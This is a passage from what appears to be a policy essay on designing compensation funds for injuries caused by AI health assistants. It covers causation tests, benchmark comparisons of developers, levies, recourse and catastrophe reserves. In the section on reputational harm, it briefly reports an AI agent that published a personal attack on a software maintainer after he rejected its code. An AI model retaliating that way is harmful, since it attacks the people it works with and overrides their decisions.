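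Privacy is a concern because people tell a health assistant things they would not tell their families. A company that wants to withhold evidence can also use privacy as an argument. On 3 December 2026 the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases ordered the release of most of the killer's conversations. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an American law on electronic communications, but the judge was not persuaded by either argument. A fund could be more discreet than a court. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an AI investigator that reads saved messages inside a protected part of the computer that the provider cannot access, and leaves out private details that the answer does not need.

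A court might reject a replay that a fund would accept. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) explains that American evidence law, including a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence, would require whoever presents such evidence to show that the process behind it is valid. That would be difficult at present because replay has been tested so little on real injuries.

### When only group figures exist

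Suppose the chest-pain logs show whether the assistant applied the rule correctly, but the developer has deleted the risk estimates. The fund can identify the ten people injured by the software error and set them aside. It cannot tell the 30 rule harms from the 20 residual harms, but it may know from trials that the rejected threshold would have led to only 20 injuries. The probability of causation is the share of injuries that the rule added:

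(50 − 20) / 50 = 60%

At a 60% probability of causation, each of the 50 people would pass the more-likely-than-not test that New Zealand's ACC applies to treatment injuries. Under proportional payment, each person would instead receive 60% of their loss.

| | More likely than not | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|
| Each person receives | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Total cost | $25 million | $15 million |
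| The 30 with rule harms | Receive their full loss | Are each $200,000 short |
| The 20 with residual harms | Each receive $500,000 for an injury the rule did not cause | Each receive $300,000 for an injury the rule did not cause |

Under the more-likely-than-not test, the public pays $10 million for injuries that its choice did not cause. The test can also leave everyone the rule injured without compensation. If the rule had added 18 injuries to the same 20, the probability that it caused any given injury would be 47%, and nobody would receive anything, although the rule had cost 18 people $500,000 each. Claimants can recover under this test only if the rule more than doubles the number of injuries.

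A strong argument for proportional payment is that the public pays for exactly the $15 million of harm it chose to accept. But a man who needs $500,000 of care would receive only 60% of that. Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer offers a compromise. It pays the full amount when radiation was at least 50% likely to be the cause, and part of it when the probability was between 20% and 50%. An AI fund could pay in full where a log shows that the rule caused the injury, and proportionally where the records are missing.

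The 60% would also be an uncertain estimate. If officials compared a million conversations under each threshold and counted 50 and 20 injuries, a 95% confidence interval for the probability would run from about 33% to 76%. Because that range includes 50%, chance could determine whether everyone or no one is paid under the more-likely-than-not test. Ten million conversations under each threshold, with the same injury rates, would narrow the range to about 53% to 66%.

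Group figures can also hide injuries. Suppose the lower threshold would have caused three lasting injuries from unnecessary procedures. If all injuries were counted together, the difference between the thresholds would fall to 27 and the probability to 54%, even though the chosen rule still injured 30 people.

### A list of presumed injuries

A fund could avoid many individual disputes with a list like the American Vaccine Injury Table. One entry might cover lasting damage from a heart attack within 24 hours of the assistant's advice to stay at home, if the logged estimate was between 0.1% and 0.2%. Without the estimate, the entry would also cover the 20 residual harms. A list settles the question of cause once for everyone, so it needs good data:

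- how many people received each kind of advice
- which of them later had a heart attack, from hospital and death records linked to the logs
- how often similar people had the same injury under a different threshold
- their age and sex, and how long after the conversation the heart attack happened

Existing AI incident databases cannot provide the evidence a claimant would need to show that the rule caused the injury. Ezell and colleagues explain that these databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which lack logs and system details. The databases also cannot show how many people followed the same advice safely. A health service could collect better data by introducing the threshold in some regions before others. It would have to update the list when a new model changed the risks.

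### Losses that do not fit a list

Some losses have no medical record and no obvious price. If an innocent man's messages are sent to the police under a rule about reporting threats, he has lost his privacy even if nothing else happens. He might also lose his job or his marriage. A flat payment that is generous for the loss of privacy alone would be far too small if he lost those too.

Damage to reputation varies just as much. Yao describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI when ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A replay could show whether a stricter rule would have blocked such statements, but not how many people believed them. A prompt public correction might be worth more to the victim than money.

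Discrimination may be invisible in any single case. Cen and colleagues describe a lawsuit by two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, who allege that the insurer State Farm examined Black customers' claims more closely. The company used almost two dozen automated tools but says employees made the final decisions. The complaint cites a survey in which Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. If race explained the whole difference, the probability that it caused any one customer's extra paperwork would be 1 − 1/1.39, or about 28%. Under a more-likely-than-not test, no customer would receive compensation, even though the group had clearly been harmed. Proportional payment would give each customer a small sum for the delay, but only a change to the rule would prevent the same harm in future claims.

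## How could a fund keep developers improving safety?

Once a fund has established what caused an injury, it has to decide how much of the cost to pass on to the developer. If it passed on all of the cost, the developer would pay for injuries resulting from a threshold it was required to use. If it passed on none, the developer would have less reason to build a more accurate assistant, and its other reasons may be weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that they have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. An example of such a harm is a heart attack at home, hours after a conversation with a chatbot.

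### How approval can freeze the error curve

The panel's threshold picks a point on a curve, and the developer's work determines where the curve lies. Ge and Zhu express this in a formula for their COVID-19 diagnosis system, which can be written as:

p_f = Q(d − Q⁻¹(p_m))

Here p_f is the share of healthy people the system wrongly flags, p_m is the share of infected people it misses, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The quantity d measures how well the system separates infected people from healthy ones, and it grows as the developer collects more training data. Raising d can lower both error rates, which moving the threshold cannot do. If p_f stays at 10%, raising d from 2 to 2.5 cuts p_m from about 24% to 11%.

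A fund that pays for every rule harm gives the developer no reward for raising d. Approval can even discourage it. Suppose the panel approved one version of the chest-pain assistant along with the threshold. A new version might miss fewer heart attacks overall but miss a few that the old one would have caught, and those people could sue over a model the panel had not approved. The company would face less legal risk by keeping the old model, even though the new one would be safer for users overall. The approval should therefore cover the 0.2% threshold and not the model that estimates the risk.

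### Comparing developers with the best system

The fund could also refuse to cover harm that a better assistant would have avoided. Suppose a rival assistant, using the same 0.2% threshold, would have sent 12 of the 30 people with rule harms to hospital. The developer would pay $6 million for those 12, and the fund would pay $9 million for the other 18. The developer would have to pay even if it had not been careless, because its assistant was worse than one that people could already use.

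The developer would save $6 million per million conversations by catching up with the rival. The rival would owe nothing under this test, but it could still raise its competitors' bills by pulling further ahead. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer used the term "yardstick competition" for this method of regulating firms by comparing them with one another.

The comparison has to include hospital visits. A rival that overstated everyone's risk would have sent all 30 people to hospital, along with many thousands who did not need to go. The benchmark system must therefore send no more people to hospital than the developer's assistant. It should also have been available at the time, in the same language and at a similar price.

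The fund should name one benchmark system in advance and compare its total injuries with the developer's. If the benchmark would have avoided 12 injuries but caused five others, the developer should pay for seven. Every injured person would still receive $500,000, whoever paid. Asking whether any rival would have avoided each injury would be a mistake. If four rivals each had an independent 40% chance of catching a given heart attack, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87%, so the developer would pay for about 26 of the 30 injuries even if all five assistants were equally good.

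Developers know the most about what is achievable, but they would benefit from a low benchmark. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar problem in negligence law. Courts often judge a company against industry practice, so an insurer that covers a whole industry may help weak firms reach the current standard but resist research that would raise it. An independent regulator should set the benchmark by running the assistants on hospital records that no developer has seen. It could include university models in the comparison, so that five companies could not hold the benchmark down by agreeing not to improve.

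A charge of $6 per conversation could put a small company out of business. That may be acceptable if its users can switch to a better assistant. The regulator could also wait a year before making a new system the benchmark. This would give small companies time to catch up, but the fund would have to pay for more avoidable injuries.

The benchmark also discourages developers from sharing safety research. A company that learned to recognise heart attacks in women more reliably would lose its advantage if it told its rivals how. A flat levy encourages sharing. If the five developers in the earlier example split the cost of the $2 million test, each would spend $0.4 million to save $0.8 million. A fund that used the benchmark could still encourage sharing by paying developers for safety methods that others adopted successfully.

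### Taxes, levies and a share of each loss

| Source of money | What it encourages | How developers could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| General taxes | The public body treats injuries as a cost of its rule | By seeking rules that move their losses to taxpayers |
| Flat levy per conversation | Joint safety research | By leaving careful competitors to pay for their injuries |
| Levy based on each developer's record | Preventing injuries | By discouraging claims or hiding evidence |
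| Developer's share of each award | Preventing injuries | By disputing claims, or sending too many people to hospital |

For many years, the main source of income for the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in the United States was a flat tax on oil, most recently nine cents a barrel. Companies paid the same rate no matter how many spills they caused. Trout argues that national funds of this type weaken companies' incentive to take care more than any other form of insurance does, and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

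A levy can also miss some of the companies whose accidents the fund covers. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service concluded that crude oil from oil sands was exempt from the tax, even though the fund can pay to clean it up when it spills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). An AI levy on health apps would leave a similar gap if people could get the same advice from a general chatbot.

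New Zealand bases some employers' levies on their claims, but claims are an unreliable guide to a small AI developer's safety. Over 100,000 conversations, the chest-pain assistant would cause an average of one harm from a defect. By chance alone, it would cause none 37% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. Tests on old hospital records would give a steadier measure. Trout describes a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

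Ge and Zhu suggest that premiums should start high and fall as insurers learn more about AI. In their example, the uncertainty halves about every 17 months. This assumes steady learning, which frequent model changes could interrupt. The fund could therefore charge a higher levy on each major new version until the regulator had tested it.

Making the developer pay a share of each award gives it a more direct reason to prevent injuries. If it paid 60% and all five developers split the rest equally, it would bear 68% of each award. Even a small share might help, since Trout thinks small deductibles can have an outsized effect on behaviour. But if the developer pays only for missed heart attacks, it can cut its bill by sending more people to hospital than the rule requires, which would undo the panel's choice. Auditors would need to check for unnecessary referrals, and the fund would need to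 charge the developer for those too.

### Paying first and recovering later

The oil fund also shows how recourse works. Someone whose property is damaged in a spill must usually claim from the company responsible first. If the company refuses or fails to settle within 90 days, she can claim from the fund, according to the National Pollution Funds Center's *About Claims Adjudication*. She can go straight to the fund if nobody knows where the oil came from. If she accepts the fund's offer, she transfers her rights against the company to the fund, which can then try to recover the money from the company.

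A person disabled by a heart attack should not have to wait 90 days for a developer's reply. An AI fund could pay for urgent care and lost wages immediately, then settle the full award and decide whether to pursue the developer.

The oil fund recovers only about $7 million to $14 million a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. Officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party in nearly half of spills. They generally cannot recover costs above a company's legal limit on liability, and many onshore sites are abandoned or uninsured. An AI fund could avoid some of these problems, because conversation logs would usually identify the developer and lawmakers would not have to cap what it owes for defects. But a start-up might close before the fund could collect, so the law should require developers to carry insurance or deposit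 money in advance.

Weak recourse would also give the developer less reason to be careful. The ten defect harms cost $5 million. If the fund could prove only four of them, the developer would pay $2 million, or 40% of the loss. To make the developer pay the full $5 million, the fund would have to charge $1.25 million for each proven case. That charge would be unfair if the fund often made mistakes, so the developer should be able to appeal to a court without delaying payment to the injured person.

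Fund officials may also avoid difficult cases against large companies. The law could let an injured person bring the claim herself if the fund took no action within a year, and keep part of any extra money she recovered.

### The right to sue and conditions for cover

If the fund replaced every lawsuit, developers would have predictable costs but could escape scrutiny over serious defects. If people could sue over everything, developers might have to pay the levy and also defend lawsuits over a threshold they did not choose. A compromise is to make the fund the exclusive remedy for rule harms but let people with defect harms either sue or accept payment from the fund.

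That compromise would lead developers to blame injuries on the rule and claimants' lawyers to look for defects. An independent investigator should first decide which caused the injury, using replay evidence where it is reliable, and a court should be able to review that decision.

The fund could also require developers to report incidents, accept audits and keep logs. Haykel argues that immunity from lawsuits can encourage companies to be open about their practices. Openness can prevent injuries because developers can only fix problems they know about. In December 2021 Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger. The child's mother overheard, the story reached the news, and Amazon quickly blocked similar responses. A fund could pass on reports like this without waiting for publicity.

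A developer may fear that reporting a defect will create evidence against it. The fund could charge less for defects that a developer reports promptly and more for those it conceals. Auditors would still need to search for unreported defects, because a developer that appears safe might just keep poor records.

A minimum standard can keep a poor system out of the fund, but it gives developers who already meet it no reason to improve. For example, Ge and Zhu would refuse insurance to a COVID-19 diagnosis system with accuracy below 80%, measured as the average of its success rates for infected and healthy people. One of the two published systems they examined failed that test. Companies can also treat safety rules as a formality, complying without trying to make their systems safer.

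If a developer has deleted a log, a compensation fund should still pay the injured person and then charge the developer. It should not refuse payment, as insurers sometimes do when a customer has broken the terms of a policy.

### When do insurers make companies safer?

Private insurers could help keep developers improving safety. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He thinks they can help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers do less to discipline companies over such accidents, and a company may underestimate the danger or lack the money to pay for the damage.

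Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have made companies safer. For frequent, less serious pollution, some studies found that insurance made things worse, and others found a weak benefit at best.

Trout favours specialist and mutual insurers because they know the industry and can share the benefits of safety research. He also wants clear, strict liability. Under vaguer rules, an insurer may find it cheaper to help customers avoid blame than to help them prevent accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, have supplied lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

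Trout would require a few frontier AI developers to each buy perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little independence from the developer. He expects a broader requirement covering many firms and small injuries to achieve little.

The chest-pain assistant is mostly outside the area where Trout expects insurance to help. He classes harm from an AI model's faulty advice to a consumer as a small product accident, which competition and reputation already give developers some reason to prevent. Those pressures are weak here because users can hardly tell which assistant misses fewer heart attacks. An insurer may therefore be able to help more than his general argument suggests, but only if the developer is liable for the injuries.

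### Expiry dates and injury counts

A better assistant changes the choice the panel faced. Suppose a new model could send 120,000 people to hospital and miss 80 heart attacks instead of 200. The panel might welcome the reduction in injuries, or accept a few more misses in return for fewer hospital visits. Approval should therefore expire, perhaps after two years, or sooner if another system performs much better in tests.

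Before each review, the fund should report to the panel:

- the number of rule harms, defect harms and residual harms, with a breakdown by age and sex
- the number of hospital visits, and any injuries from unnecessary procedures
- the injuries that the benchmark system would have avoided
- the amount paid by the public and by each developer

These figures should come from hospital records as well as claims, because some injured people will never apply. Even if the panel's prediction of 30 rule harms per million conversations is correct, a count of 35 or more would happen by chance about one time in five. A count of 45 or more would happen less than 1% of the time and should trigger an early review.

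Changing the rules very often would also cause problems. Trout points out that liability insurers need fairly stable rules to set prices and decide which safety measures are worth paying for.

Governments can also miss deadlines. Congress let the oil tax expire at the end of 1994 and did not restore it until 2006. The tax lapsed again in 2018, was revived, and lapsed once more at the end of 2025, according to The Tax Adviser. If approval of the chest-pain rule lapsed, injured people should stay covered. The developer should then have to choose its own threshold and pay for the injuries its choice caused, which would give it a strong reason to request a review on time.

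### Lobbying for a cheaper rule

Once a fund pays for rule harms, developers gain whenever a public body turns one of their decisions into a rule. Suppose a developer persuaded the panel to adopt a standard list of heart attack symptoms that omitted the ones women tend to report. The harm to the woman whose risk the assistant underestimated would then appear to be a rule harm, and the public would pay her $500,000. A vague rule, such as a rule against causing unnecessary alarm, could cover almost any missed heart attack.

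The law should let the panel approve only value trade-offs and leave developers responsible for accuracy. Before the panel votes, an independent actuary should publish how much each option would save or cost developers, hospitals and the fund. If a developer earns a fee for each hospital visit avoided, it should return enough of that money that it gains nothing from a riskier threshold.

The fund's managers should be able to argue against expensive rules. Trout notes that American car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory, so those who pay for injuries sometimes campaign for safety. But governments may want to attract AI companies. Tran warns that state-backed compensation could contribute to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. This could happen if countries competed to take over developers' losses.

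### Losses that could empty the fund

AI can repeat the same mistake on a great many people. Ge and Zhu cite a system that reads a CT scan in 0.744 minutes, compared with 3.623 minutes for a doctor. At those speeds, 100 copies of a faulty system could reach nearly 500 times as many patients as one doctor making the same mistake.

Ordinary variation in the number of injuries would not threaten a large chest-pain fund. Over ten million conversations, the fund could expect 300 injuries caused by the rule, costing $150 million. If the injuries were independent, the total would usually stay within about $17 million of that. But a faulty update that caused 100 extra lasting injuries per million conversations would add $500 million over the same ten million conversations. The fund could try to recover this from the developer, but the developer might not have the money.

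The oil fund had $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and can spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP and the other responsible companies about $67 billion. The fund survived because those companies could pay most of the bill themselves. The fund can pay claims only from its own money, and if it runs short, the law sets the order in which unpaid claims are paid (LegalFix's *§ 9509. Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*). A spending cap keeps one disaster from using up the money for later claimants, but may leave some of that disaster's victims unpaid.

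An AI fund could keep a separate account for catastrophes, so that a single catastrophe could not stop payments for ordinary injuries. Developers' own insurance would pay first. If that ran out, all developers could contribute after the event, as American nuclear operators must. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. It argues that sharing the remaining liability would encourage developers to police one another.

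Private insurance alone is unlikely to be enough. Insurers told Trout that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million unless the industry forms a mutual, as he, Kvist and Dattani have proposed, or the government makes insurers provide cover jointly. Insurers have also priced recognised dangers much better than surprises such as the September 11 attacks.

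A government may have to promise money for the largest losses. Developers could take more risks if they expected a rescue, so the government should charge them for this protection in advance. It should compensate victims without protecting the shareholders of a developer whose carelessness caused the disaster.

### Two complete designs

The amounts below are for one million conversations. Both designs require audits, incident reports and retained logs, and use a separate account for catastrophes.

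| | Publicly funded | Developer-funded |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 30 with rule harms and 10 with defect harms | All 60 injured people |
| Initial cost | $20 million | $30 million |
| Final payer | The public pays $9 million; the developer repays $6 million under the benchmark and up to $5 million for defects | The developer pays 60% of each award; all developers share the rest |
| Lawsuits | Only for defect harms, as an alternative to payment | Only for deliberate harm or concealment |
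| When approval expires | The developer pays for its own choice of threshold | The developer keeps paying, and may choose its own threshold |

The publicly funded design makes the public body pay for injuries that even the best available assistant would have caused under its rule, which gives that body a direct reason to reconsider the threshold if those injuries rise. But the fund must separate rule harms from residual harms and defect harms, and its managers must defend the benchmark against companies with more technical knowledge. The 20 people with residual harms receive nothing, and taxpayers pay whenever recourse fails. The leading developer owes nothing for the 18 rule harms, so it has little financial reason to prevent them unless greater safety wins it customers.

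The developer-funded design is simpler for injured people because they do not have to show which kind of harm they suffered. It also rewards every improvement, including one by the company that already has the best assistant. But people lose most of their power to sue over defects, and developers must pay for injuries that result from a threshold they cannot refuse. The public body can choose a threshold that saves hospitals money, and it does not have to pay for the injuries. The average cost would be $30 per conversation, which the developer of a free assistant could not afford. A health service could pay part of it from the $40 million saved on hospital visits, but taxpayers would then help fund this design too.
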